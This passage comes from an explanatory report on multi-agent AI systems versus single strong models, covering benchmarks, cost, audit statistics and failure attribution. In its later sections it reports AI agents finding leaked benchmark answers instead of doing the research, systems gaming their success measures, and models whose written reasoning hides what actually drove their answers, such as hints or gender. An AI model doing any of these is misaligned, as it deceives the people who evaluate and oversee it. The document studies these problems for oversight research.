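| Filling gaps in a formal mathematical proof | 19.0 | 54.8 | +187.7% |
| Spreading parts of a model across processors | 0.750 | 0.820 | +9.2% |
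| Choosing which data to label | 0.560 | 0.550 | −1.6% |
| Exploiting a flaw in a browser | 6.00 | 7.00 | +16.7% |
| Fast processor code for an attention layer | 11.83 | 16.54 | +39.8% |
| Fast processor code for generating a token | 2.36 | 2.16 | −7.9% |
| Fast processor code for an image network | 6.29 | 8.33 | +32.5% |
| Designing a stiff beam from limited material | 11.50 | 11.70 | +1.7% |

The teams' average advantage is 27%, or 12% without the proof task. With a budget of only ten agents, one team beats the best of ten separate agents by 10% on average, or by 3% without the proof task. So most of the advantage on the other tasks comes from having several teams to choose from.

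The clearest sign of added ability comes from the code for the attention layer. The best of 50 separate agents scored 11.77 and the best of 100 scored 11.83, so another few hundred would probably have added little. Yet eight of the ten teams beat the best of the 100 separate agents. On the token-generation task, by contrast, almost every attempt failed and scored zero, so agents had little to share.

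### Mean, spread and number of attempts

Wang and colleagues explain these results with a simple model of best-of-N. Suppose that the score of one attempt follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, a measure of how much attempts vary. The expected best of *N* independent attempts is then

expected best ≈ *μ* + *σ* × √(2 ln *N*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A higher mean raises the result by the same amount at any budget. More attempts help only through the square root of a logarithm, which grows extremely slowly.

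The square root is an approximation, and it is too high for small *N*. It gives 2.15 for ten attempts and 3.03 for a hundred, while the exact multipliers are 1.54 and 2.51. Going from ten attempts to a hundred therefore raises the expected best by only about one standard deviation.

If a budget of *B* agents pays for teams of size *k*, the number of attempts is *B* ÷ *k*. In the network task, one agent scored 52.1 on average with a standard deviation of 11.8, and one team of ten scored 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. With the exact multipliers, the model predicts:

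- **100 separate agents:** 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 ≈ 81.7
- **Ten teams of ten:** 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 ≈ 92.1

The measured results were 81.5 and 95.1. Making a tenth as many attempts lowered the teams' result by about one standard deviation, but their higher mean raised it by more than two.

If results from single agents and teams have the same standard deviation, teams of ten must raise the mean by 1.30 standard deviations to match the same number of agents working alone on a budget of 20 agents. The required gain falls to 0.97 at 100 agents and 0.73 at 1,000, so larger budgets favour improving each attempt over making more of them. A builder can estimate the means and standard deviations from a few trial runs of each design.

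The estimate can still be wrong, because many real scores don't follow a bell curve. On 9 of the 12 tasks, the model correctly predicted whether teams would win. For the attention layer, it predicted a gain of 0.8% instead of the measured 39.8%, because the single agents' scores were bunched just below a limit that few of them got past.

The measured figures are uncertain too. Each task had only ten or eleven team runs, so the "best of ten teams" is nearly always the best run the researchers saw, and one lucky team can determine it.

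### Ten teams of ten against one team of 100

In this model, one big team is a single attempt, so its expected score is its mean, and adding members helps only if it raises that mean. Wang and colleagues ran teams of up to 100 agents on four tasks (gravity, groundwater, networks and the attention layer). On all four, the average score was lower with 100 members than with 64, and ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%. On two of the four, the team of 100 also did worse than the best of 100 separate agents.

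Copying is a likely cause. In one nine-agent team on the groundwater task, six of the eight teammates resubmitted a newly posted solution within ten minutes, and eight of the nine agents finished with the same score. Copying spreads a good idea quickly, but it also ends the search for others. Ten teams that can't see each other's work may settle on ten different solutions.

The evidence on very large teams is thin, though. Wang and colleagues ran only one or two teams of 100 per task, because one such team on the attention layer needs 140 expensive processors at once. In the largest teams, the forum's index listed only the newest 100 posts and the unread ones, so members may have missed useful older posts. Ten isn't always the best team size, either. On the network task, two teams of 50 both got the maximum score of 100. When fewer than 100 agents were available in total, teams of two to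 six did best on several tasks.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the forum with a manager agent that assigned work to the other nine agents and collected their reports. These workers couldn't talk to each other. On the three tasks they report, the managed teams did worse at every budget than both forum teams and separate agents. On the groundwater task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while forum teams averaged 76.5. Workers had to wait for the manager and could share discoveries only through it.

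This result doesn't refute the case for pairing a strong planner with cheap workers, because the manager here was the same small model as its workers and every agent could attempt the whole task alone. Cursor's database was far too big for one agent, and the planners in its mixed runs were stronger models than the workers.

### Longer sessions, or a better model

A builder could also let each agent work longer. Wang and colleagues tested this on the network task with 101 agents, whose average score rose from 52.0 after 6 hours to 52.7 after 12. Doubling the cost is worthwhile only if the average rises by about 3.4 points, so running two agents for 6 hours was a better use of the budget than running one for 12.

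With two agents, the whole gain came from having a second attempt, not from teamwork. A team of two averaged 57.4 after six hours, and the better of two agents that never communicated averaged 57.6. The agents were working to a 12-hour limit, and might have paced themselves differently with a six-hour one.

This is only one task, but it is evidence against the idea that a lone agent always catches up if it gets more time. It doesn't contradict the argument that some problems need long chains of reasoning, because six hours already allow a great deal of reasoning.

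Another option is to buy a stronger model. Wang and colleagues compared the Qwen teams with GPT-5.6 Sol agents at the same cost. They priced each 12-hour Qwen agent at about $18 on most tasks, based on processor time, so a team of ten cost about as much as one or two Sol agents. When each side spent the price of five Sol agents, the Qwen teams won four of the eight tasks. On the proof task, for example, eight teams scored 52.0 and five Sol agents scored 47.9. Sol won the groundwater, advertisement and attention-layer tasks, and narrowly won the task of spreading parts of a model across processors.

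On some tasks, Sol's scores varied little from run to run, so more Sol agents added little, while more Qwen teams kept improving the best result. But the comparison may slightly favour Qwen, because it assumes the highest plausible price for caching Sol's prompts. Pricing Qwen by token instead of by processor time would favour it further, raising its wins to six of eight. With so few Sol runs per task, a fair reading is that the two are about level at equal cost.

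Teams helped much less when their agents ran on a better model. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams were well ahead on the groundwater task and the attention layer, but their lead on the image network shrank from 11% at a budget of ten agents to 2% at a hundred. Separate agents led by about a point on the proof task, and also led on the browser task until both reached the maximum score. The two tied on three other tasks. When one agent already does well, teammates add little, which matches the threshold Kim and colleagues found.

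### When nothing scores the attempts

All 12 tasks have an automatic scorer that can pick the best result. On ten, agents could also check their scores while working. The two exceptions were choosing which data to label, where the teams lost slightly, and spreading parts of a model across processors, where they won by 9%. Two tasks are too few to show how much the feedback mattered.

Without a scorer, a builder loses most of the advantage of running several teams. Picking one of the ten network teams at random would give an expected score of 79.0 instead of 95.1. That is still far above the 52.1 expected from a random single agent, but the teams reached 79.0 with the help of scores that showed which ideas to copy. Their average might also drop if they had to judge ideas by argument alone.

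In a study from NTT Research and Harvard, described in Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, each agent saw only part of a national flag, and the group had to agree on the country. The game ended when at least 85% of the agents named the same country for three rounds in a row, or when they ran out of steps. Groups of 16 did best. Smaller groups didn't see enough of the flag, and larger ones split into camps whose members confirmed each other's guesses.

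In this game a group can do something one agent can't, because no agent sees the whole flag. The best group size would probably change if each agent saw more or less of it, so 16 isn't a general rule. But a larger group saw more of the flag and still did worse, because its members couldn't find out which camp was right.

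## How each kind of system is tested and measured

In the flag game, the researchers knew which country was right and could score every group. Outside a game, a developer has to decide what to score. For a strong assistant, the developer usually scores the answer or the finished task, for example by checking whether a program passes its tests. A system of many small calls produces thousands of intermediate outputs, so its developer also needs to know how often one output is wrong, whether the mistakes skew the combined result in one direction, how many items the system finishes per minute, and what each item costs.

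Grading a large number of finished tasks takes a lot of work, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate of how often an agent succeeds. If an agent completes 8 of 10 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 44% to 97%. One run over a thousand inspection reports gives a developer a thousand outputs to grade, but good grades on those outputs don't guarantee a good overall result.

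### Accurate outputs and a wrong total

Suppose that 20 of the thousand reports describe a cracked valve. The calls correctly flag 90% of these and wrongly flag 5% of the other 980, which gives 18 real cases and 49 false ones. The reduce step therefore counts 67 cracked valves, more than three times the true number, even though the calls classified 94.9% of the reports correctly.

Adding more reports partly cancels out random mistakes, but a bias stays the same size relative to the total. The total can also be correct when individual reports are wrong. If the calls miss 10 of the 20 cracked valves and report cracks in 10 sound ones, the total is right and per-report accuracy is 98%, but half of the valves on the repair list are fine. Testing the total is enough for a manager who only wants to know how common cracks are, but a repair crew needs that list tested.

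Outputs that are each correct can also combine into a mistake. Suppose one agent sees that valves are running low and orders fifty, and another reads a different report of the same shortage and also orders fifty. Both followed their instructions, but the company now has twice the valves it needs. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that accidents can arise this way even when every component works as designed, and concludes that checking each component can't replace checking the whole system.

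A developer therefore needs to test both single outputs and the whole system. Testing single outputs takes little effort and shows which prompt to fix. Testing the whole system on a small job that people have already worked out correctly by hand catches bias, duplicates and faults in the reduce step.

### Reporting a cost frontier

A quality score alone makes expensive systems look good because it leaves out cost. A cost frontier is the set of systems that no other system beats on both quality and cost. A developer can find it by listing every configuration's score and price, then crossing out any that another configuration beats on both.

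In the Cohere team's tests with Sol as the lead, only four of the nine configurations are on the frontier: Sol alone (57.7 points for $0.38), Luna testers (58.1 for $0.48), Luna explorers (60.5 for $0.50) and Sol explorers (63.6 for $1.24). Using Sol workers for all three stages cost more ($2.55) and scored lower (63.2) than using Sol explorers. The frontier is uncertain because each score averages only three runs. Luna testers are on it only because they scored 0.4 points more than Sol alone, which could easily be luck. A good report includes the spread between runs as well as the average.

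Buyers care about money, but prices change quickly. Leins and colleagues count tokens instead, because cost and waiting time depend on the provider. If a report gives input and output tokens separately for each model, readers can calculate the cost at current prices. The count has to cover everything the job used, including failed attempts, extra votes and the reduce step.

Leins and colleagues also divide tokens by accuracy to get the number of tokens used per right answer. This ratio is useful, but it can favour a system that few people would want. For example, a cheap system that gets 50% right at 1 cent per item costs 2 cents per right answer, while a stronger one that gets 90% right at 3 cents per item costs 3.3 cents. The stronger system costs 2 cents more per item and prevents an average of 0.4 errors per item, so it is the better buy whenever an error does more than 5 cents of damage.

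Evaluators also need a rule for scoring runs that crash or stop early. Leins and colleagues retried technical failures but counted an answer that hit the output limit as wrong. The choice of rule can change a ranking. For example, the LOTUS team's score of 0.262 for DocETL leaves out the roughly one-third of runs that failed, and counting those as zero would lower it to about 0.175. A user could instead rerun every failure until it worked, which would keep the score but raise the cost by up to half. Either treatment is defensible if evaluators state which one they used.

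A frontier is only as fair as the tests behind it, so every configuration needs the same effort in tuning its prompts.

### Waiting for the slowest call

A reduce step that needs every output has to wait for the slowest call. If 1% of calls are slow and a job waits for 100 calls, the chance that none is slow is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so about 63% of jobs are late. If each job waits for 1,000 calls, almost all jobs are late.

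The average latency of a call is therefore a poor guide to how long the job will take. For a map step of 100 simultaneous calls, half of all jobs take at least as long as the 99.3rd percentile of single calls, the time that only 7 calls in 1,000 exceed. If no more than 1% of jobs can be late, no more than about 1 call in 10,000 can be slow. Measuring a rate that low takes tens of thousands of calls at realistic load.

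The harness can greatly increase the delay caused by slow calls. Suppose it processes the thousand inspection reports 100 at a time, a normal call takes 5 seconds, and 1% take 60. If the harness waits for each batch of 100 to finish before starting the next, about six of the ten batches will contain a slow call, and the map step will take 400 seconds on average, compared with 50 if there were no slow calls. If it starts a new call whenever one finishes, the map step will take less than two minutes even with ten slow calls.

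A harness can also send a second copy of any call that is running late and use whichever answer arrives first. Google's MapReduce library did this with the last unfinished tasks of a job. If the copies are slow independently of the originals, both will be slow for only 1 call in 10,000. The share of late jobs then falls from 63% to about 1%, and the harness makes roughly 1% more calls. This works when a busy machine at the provider caused the delay, but it does little when the report is unusually long or leads the model to reason in circles, because the copy will be slow too.

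A developer can also finish without the stragglers, but this is risky because long and confusing reports may contain the most faults. The developer should at least count the missing items and check some by hand.

### What a clean sample rules out

A million outputs are too many to read, so people check a random sample. If they check 300 and find no errors, the error rate could still be about 1%, or 10,000 errors in the million. At that rate, a sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so by the usual 95% standard, an error-free sample rules out only rates above about 1%.

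In general, *n* clean checks rule out error rates above about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 clean checks, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes 30,000. The size of the collection hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 300 checks are as informative about ten million outputs as about one million. If the checkers find three errors in their 300 checks, the best estimate is 1%, but rates up to about 2.6% remain plausible.

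Checking 300 outputs at one minute each takes five hours. Paying a reviewer for that time costs far more than the 40 cents spent on having Haiku 5.5 read the thousand inspection reports, so the audit can easily be the largest expense on a cheap job.

A plain random sample is nearly useless for rare cases. Suppose that 200 of a million customer emails contain a threat. A sample of 300 has only a 6% chance of including one. If the model labels 150 emails as threats, people can read all 150 to find the false alarms. The missed threats are much harder to find, because they are among the other 999,850 emails. If the model gives each email a score, the checkers can take most of their sample from emails that scored close to the cut-off and then weight the results to match the full collection. They still need to include some emails with low scores, in case the model gives low scores to a whole type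 of threat.

Checking a sample works well when each output stands alone, but a program written by a strong agent needs tests that run the whole thing. For example, Cursor's best-organised database engine had 9,908 lines of code. If a reviewer sampled 300 of them and found nothing wrong, about a hundred lines in the engine could still be faulty, and one of those might corrupt every record.

### Correcting a million machine labels with a thousand human ones

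An audit can also fix the estimate, using a method that statisticians call prediction-powered inference. It combines cheap machine labels for everything with human labels for a small random sample:

estimate = average machine label + average of (human label − machine label) in the sample

The sample shows how far the machine labels are off on average, and the formula removes that bias from the total.

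Suppose a company wants to know what share of its two million support emails are about billing. A model labels every email and marks 12.0% as billing. People then label a random 1,000 of the emails. Of these, 40 are marked as billing only by the model and 10 only by the people. The average difference, human minus model, is (10 − 40) ÷ 1,000, or −3.0 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 9.0%.

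The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the sample. The variance of the differences is 50 ÷ 1,000 − 0.03² = 0.0491, and the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.0491 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.4 percentage points

so the share is probably between 7.6% and 10.4%. The machine labels alone would have given a margin of less than 0.05 points around the wrong number. The thousand human labels alone would have given a margin of about 1.8 points, and the company would have needed about 1,670 of them to do as well as the combination.

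The method works better when the machine labels are more accurate. If the model had disagreed with people on only 10 of the thousand emails, the margin would be about 0.6 points, which would take more than 8,000 human labels to match without the model. If it had disagreed on 200, the machine labels would add so much noise that the company should ignore them. Refined versions of the method weight the machine labels according to how useful they are in the sample.

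The correction applies only to the total. The company knows that the model marked about 60,000 too many emails as yes, but not which ones. The sample has to be random, and the formula treats the human labels as correct. An estimate for one country or product needs its own checked sample, because the model's bias may differ there.

### Kinds of failure

A success rate doesn't show a developer what to fix. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), working with IBM Research, made this criticism of benchmarks for agents that manage computer systems. They recommend sorting failures with the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which their group at UC Berkeley built from a close analysis of 150 logs (step-by-step records of runs) for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*.

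MAST lists 14 kinds of failure in three groups. Some come from the system's design, such as when an agent disobeys the task description, repeats steps or loses the conversation history. Others arise between agents, such as when one ignores another's input or goes ahead without asking about something unclear. The rest concern checking, such as when an agent stops too early or approves a wrong result. The full MAST data set has more than 1,600 labelled logs from seven systems.

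The most frequent failure may not be the one that makes runs fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to successful runs as well as failed ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, steps were repeated in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones, while incorrect checking appeared in 66% of failed runs and only 14% of successful ones. A developer who counted only the failed runs would have worked on repeated steps first. Incorrect checking had the largest gap between failed and successful runs with all three models.

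Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks*, also found that runs with more checking succeeded more often. They used GPT-5.5 to classify each step in 193 single-agent runs on command-line tasks. The third of runs with the least checking succeeded 36% of the time, and the third with the most succeeded 74% of the time. Checking may not explain the whole gap, because an agent that gets stuck never has a finished result to check.

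The same audit covered six multi-agent set-ups. Their agents went off track two to five times as often as a single agent, nearly always by repeating something already tried. Between 4% and 30% of messages were irrelevant to the agent that received them, with the highest shares in the set-ups that compressed messages most. Measures like these can reveal waste even when a team gets the right answer.

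MAST was developed from systems whose agents share a workspace and a coordinator, so it doesn't fit every team. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that each keep a private context, and argues that lost history and repeated steps, as MAST defines them, don't arise there. Other failures take their place. For example, one agent may have an ability that the others never discover.

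### Blaming the right step

To repair a system, a developer also needs to know where a run went wrong. *MAESTRO* (2026) notes that faulty runs often finish without any error message, so somebody has to read the log. Researchers have tried to get models to do this, mostly using a benchmark called Who&When. It has 184 logs of failed multi-agent runs, in which people marked the agent at fault and the decisive step, which is the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed.

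When the benchmark came out in 2025, the best results were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, with plain prompts. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain prompt with its own method on three other models. The table gives the range across models.

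| Test | Right agent | Right step |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Best results in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Five 2026 models, plain prompt, short logs | 57.1–66.7% | 42.9–52.4% |
| Five 2026 models, plain prompt, long logs | 57.1–82.1% | 25.0–39.3% |
| Three other 2026 models, whole log in one prompt | 62.0–62.5% | 14.7–17.9% |
| The same three models with DeFA | 68.5–72.3% | 48.9–52.7% |

Models have clearly improved at this, but they still miss the step about half the time, and more often in long logs. The differences between the five models mean little because the test sets are small. The models' percentages imply 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so the best model got only four more long logs right than the worst.

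DeFA first identifies which earlier results each step used. It then marks the steps that may have broken the task's requirements, follows their effects through the log, and has a model judge which correction would have made the run succeed. In one log, the system gave a wrong count at step 19, and DeFA correctly traced the error to step 16, where an agent had overlooked one of the films in a table that another agent retrieved at step 12.

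DeFA's advantage is mostly in finding the exact faulty step. The plain prompt found that step in at most 18% of runs, but came within one step in about 46% and within three steps in 61% to 73%. DeFA came within three steps in 69% to 72%. A developer who reads a few steps on either side anyway may gain little from DeFA's more elaborate method, but a program that repairs the faulty step automatically would need the exact one.

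A model's internal activations may also contain information about errors that is missing from its answers. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of Qwen 7B, a small open model. The classifier found the faulty step in 47.6% of the short logs, while the model itself identified it in at most 14.3% when asked. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, because it was trained on labelled failures.

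### How far to trust the blame scores

Scores are low partly because the "right" step can be a matter of opinion. If one agent misreads a date and a second agent has the original document but doesn't look at it, correcting either agent would save the run. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that earlier findings of poor performance are largely due to benchmarks that accept only one cause. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes a related distinction between the step where an error enters a run and the step where fixing it would prevent the failure.

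People also find long logs hard. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators marked the critical step in 486 failed runs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.91 for runs that averaged 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs that averaged 120. So a model that disagrees with the official label on a long coding run isn't always wrong.

Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by causing the failure themselves. *Who&When Pro* replayed successful runs up to a chosen step and injected an error there, producing 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. Scores are much higher on this benchmark. In Deng and colleagues' tests on 300 of its text logs, the plain prompt found the exact step 68% to 72% of the time, and DeFA found it 76% to 80% of the time.

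But injected errors can be too easy to spot. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-counting classifier that looks at one step at a time, so it can't compare that step with the rest of the run. In two of the benchmark's agent systems, it found the faulty step 95% to 100% of the time. In one of these systems, a text-game agent, the log contains no reasoning after the injected error, so picking the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these logs scored almost perfectly, then lost 31 to 99 points when they filled in reasoning after the error.

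Natural failures, which agents produce on their own, don't carry such clues. On another benchmark, a similar classifier beat GPT-4.1 on injected errors, 65.7% to 48.1%, but lost on natural ones, 20.0% to 54.5%. Results on natural failures are therefore a better guide for developers, even though the labels for those failures are less certain.

It also isn't clear that a single agent is easier to debug than a team. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves single-agent runs out of its test on Who&When Pro because scores on them are nearly perfect. But in those runs only one agent could have caused the failure, and both systems in which Xu and Gao found these clues are single agents.

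### When more agents spoil the test

A larger group of agents can also make a test less valid, because it has more chances to come across the answers while searching the web. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports results on the 1,266 questions of BrowseComp for a single agent and for a lead agent with subagents. After the release, Anthropic searched the logs again with an improved check for unintended solutions, such as finding a leaked answer instead of doing the research, and flagged 11 questions (0.87%) in the multi-agent run and 3 (0.24%) in the best single-agent run.

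That is almost four times the rate. Such a difference is plausible, because if one searcher has a 0.24% chance per question of hitting a leak, four independent searchers have a chance of nearly 1%. But the evidence is thin. The 3 single-agent cases are only those that an earlier check had missed, so the two counts aren't strictly comparable. Even if they were, 14 cases would split at least this unevenly by chance about 6% of the time if both set-ups were equally prone to the problem.

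The leaks had little effect on the scores. Anthropic blocked them and reran the 11 multi-agent questions, and 8 of the answers were still correct. It marked the 3 single-agent answers as wrong without a rerun. Each score fell by three questions, from 86.81% to 86.57% for the multi-agent system and from 83.97% to 83.73% for the single agent. If Anthropic had also marked all 11 multi-agent answers as wrong, the multi-agent system's lead would have been 2.2 points instead of 2.8.

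## Whether small steps are easier to check than long reasoning

Even a developer who knows how often a system is wrong may need to find out whether one particular answer rests on sound reasoning. Checking a long proof or a four-hour coding session means following a great deal of text, while a small call has a short input and a short output that a person can often read in under a minute. Some researchers therefore expect systems of small calls to be easier to supervise. Their argument has three premises:

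1. Each step is short enough for a person to judge.
2. Everything that passes from one step to the next is readable.
3. If every step is sound, the final result is sound.

### Factored cognition

The argument comes mainly from Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, and from Ought, a research non-profit. Christiano sat on Ought's board (Filan, 2021). In *Factored Cognition*, Ought uses the title term to mean breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks.

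A 2018 talk by Ought connects the idea to iterated amplification, a training method that Christiano proposed. Copies of a model each answer part of a hard question, and the model learns to give the combined answer in a single step. Copies of the improved model can then answer parts of a still harder question. The hope is that people will only have to check small tasks, even when the whole question is too hard for them.

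Ought (2022) later made a broader case for supervising a system's process, which means checking that each step is the right thing to do. The alternative is to supervise outcomes, by training or judging the system on how good its final results are. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. Similarly, a person could check any step of a system that reviewed the research on iron supplements by listing the studies, assessing whether each was a randomised trial with a low risk of bias, dropping those that weren't and summarising the rest.

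Ought gives two reasons to prefer supervising a system's steps over its outcomes. Some outcomes, such as the effects of a policy over decades, arrive too late to learn from. And a system trained on a measure of success may find ways to raise it without doing what people wanted.

Ought also concedes that developers can almost always improve any one score by training all the parts of a system together on the final result. A commenter on the forum version of its essay argued that people's limited supervision time might be better spent describing the desired outcome more precisely.

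### Can people judge a single step?

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested this with human judges. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false, such as that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The expert then built a case for the claim out of smaller claims and short quotes, and another expert added quotes against it. Each judge saw one step of the case, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely that step's claim was to be true. The case passed only if every step did.

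Ought analysed 49 cases, whose longest versions had about four steps each. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With a rule that rejected a case if any judge gave any step a probability below about 23%, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones.

But Ought chose that cut-off after seeing the data. Under another rule, a case passed if about three quarters of the judges thought each step more likely right than wrong. Nine of the 25 false claims then passed, and 12 of the 24 true ones failed. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. Cases with an extra layer of smaller claims did not do clearly better than cases without one, so the experiment doesn't show that dividing an argument more finely helps.

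Ought's own staff wrote the claims and the cases, and knew the purpose of the experiment. Judging what a critic meant is also much harder than checking whether a call copied the right amount from an invoice. The results are therefore a warning about arguments in ordinary language, but provide little evidence about routine office work.

Long chains can be hard to check even when each step is easy. A person can check one move in the Towers of Hanoi in about ten seconds, but would need about 2,900 hours to check every move in MAKER's run. A checker who occasionally rejects a sound step will also reject many long arguments that are sound. In practice, ordinary code or another model has to do most of the checking, and people look at a sample.

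### Does the text contain everything that mattered?

The harness passes text from call to call, so a builder can read it in the log, but the text may not mean what it seems to mean. Ought's essay cites MuZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess. One of its parts looks like a model of how the game works, but training adjusted all the parts together to win, so that part's output need not match anything a person would recognise. Messages between agents could similarly drift from their apparent meaning if developers trained a whole team only on its final scores.

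A clear message can also leave out what decided the answer. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, repeat an example in which GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job. It preferred a 26-year-old woman to a 54-year-old man 74% of the time. With the candidates' genders swapped, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age and skills but never gender.

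Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes faithful reasoning as reasoning in which the question influences the answer only through the written steps. In an unfaithful model, the question can also influence the answer without going through those steps.

Separate calls can block part of that shortcut. Suppose a user asks whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, and adds that the answer is probably no. One call can look up when The Shins formed and another when Paramore did, and neither needs to include the user's guess. A final call then compares the two years, 1996 and 2004.

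*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with two ways of answering sub-questions. It tested a model with the same base as Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions.

| | Ordinary reasoning in one call | Sub-questions in one call | Sub-questions in separate calls |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
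| Right answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

With separate calls, the answers depended more on the written steps, and the user's suggestion did less than half as much damage. Asking sub-questions within one call made the damage worse, so the protection came from separating the calls rather than from the question format. However, accuracy fell by 4.2 points. The model got 79.7% right with no written reasoning, so separate calls kept only about a third of the accuracy gained from reasoning. Some sub-questions made no sense without the original question, which probably explains part of the loss.

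The planted mistakes are an imperfect test, because a model that notices a mistake and corrects it also keeps its answer. The test of the user's suggestion is more convincing. Still, this evidence comes from one early model on four sets of questions.

Luo and colleagues rebuilt the method for three 2026 models and found less benefit. They used 100 questions that tend to bring out social stereotypes. For each fact in a question, they measured how much changing it altered the answer and how often the explanation cited it. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measurements. Answering sub-questions separately raised the score by 0.045 to 0.095, from starting values of 0.62 to 0.78, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. They also tested whether the explanation helps another model predict the answer to a changed question. On this measure, two models improved slightly and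 one got worse.

For one of the models, the team also counted facts that strongly affected answers but rarely appeared in explanations. Ordinary reasoning had 12 of these hidden influences, and using separate sub-questions didn't reduce the number. This may be partly because the model still has all the information when it writes the sub-questions. If it favours the woman in the nursing example, it can write sub-questions mainly about qualities she has.

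Luo and colleagues' remedy is to delete from the question every fact that isn't in the explanation, then ask again in a fresh call. If the explanation doesn't include gender, the new call omits the candidates' genders. This halved the number of hidden influences to six. It didn't reduce the number on a smaller model, whose explanations included different facts from one run to the next. The method also needs another model to find and delete the facts correctly.

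### When every step looks plausible

If every step of an argument is valid and starts from true facts, the conclusion is true. Outside mathematics, though, a checker can usually decide only that each step is likely to be right, and the chance of an error somewhere grows with the number of steps. If a conclusion needs 20 independent steps and each is 95% likely to be right, the conclusion has about a 36% chance of being fully supported. A checker who asks only whether each step is more likely right than wrong would approve all 20.

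Judges can also fail to notice that evidence is missing. One false claim in Ought's experiment was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading. The judges accepted the case, although nothing in it tied the excitement to the politics. The reviewer was excited about the film's artistic view of history. The opposing expert could reply only with quotes from the review, and no quote could show that evidence was absent. Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims that passed under the three-quarters rule.

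In other cases, the evidence meant something else in context. For example, the claim that a film was about high-school activists relied on quotes that called the characters "kids" and "brats". The review made clear elsewhere that they were adults, but the evidence for this was spread over several passages and hard to fit into a short rebuttal.

Steps that are each right on their own can also add up to a wrong result, as with the two agents that each ordered fifty valves. Suppose a valve starts to leak once its gap has grown by 1 mm, and engineers widen the gap ten times, by 0.2 mm each time. If ten reviewers each see only one change, each can correctly conclude that 0.2 mm is harmless, and together they can approve a valve that leaks.

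Ought suggested using more, simpler steps and letting opponents make claims of their own, but hadn't tested either. More steps would make each judgement easier but create more places where information can be lost. Another option is to let someone see the whole argument. In debate, an earlier proposal in which AI systems argue opposite sides, the judge usually reads the entire exchange before deciding.

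This matters most when whoever builds the argument wants it to pass. The experts who argued for false claims wanted their arguments to pass, and they could choose where to divide them. A model whose training rewards convincing answers may learn to do something similar.

### One record to read

If a reviewer needs to check the whole argument, it may be better to have it in one place. A single strong model leaves one record of what it considered, what it rejected and why it acted, while a swarm may spread the same information over a thousand logs. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only its actions and outputs.

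Transformers need written steps to solve long serial problems, which is also a theoretical reason to expect useful records. In line with this, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) argues that a task's difficulty affects how much the written reasoning contributes to the answer.

But the theory concerns only the steps needed to solve a problem. It doesn't imply that the model will write down its motives, and a harmful decision can be easy enough to need no written steps.

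Even when all the reasoning is in one place, there can be a lot of it to read. Haiku 5.5's longest pelican run was about 50,000 words, which would take a person more than three hours to read. Another model has to read most long records.

### How complete is the record?

Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

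These rates depend heavily on the method. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test on DeepSeek-R1 and found an acknowledgement rate of 74.8%. Its hints were more explicit, its judge accepted a wider range of wordings as a mention, and the model may have changed in the meantime. Exame also cites work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being explicitly mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures. Even so, about a quarter of the answers that a hint influenced in *Lie to Me* didn't acknowledge it.

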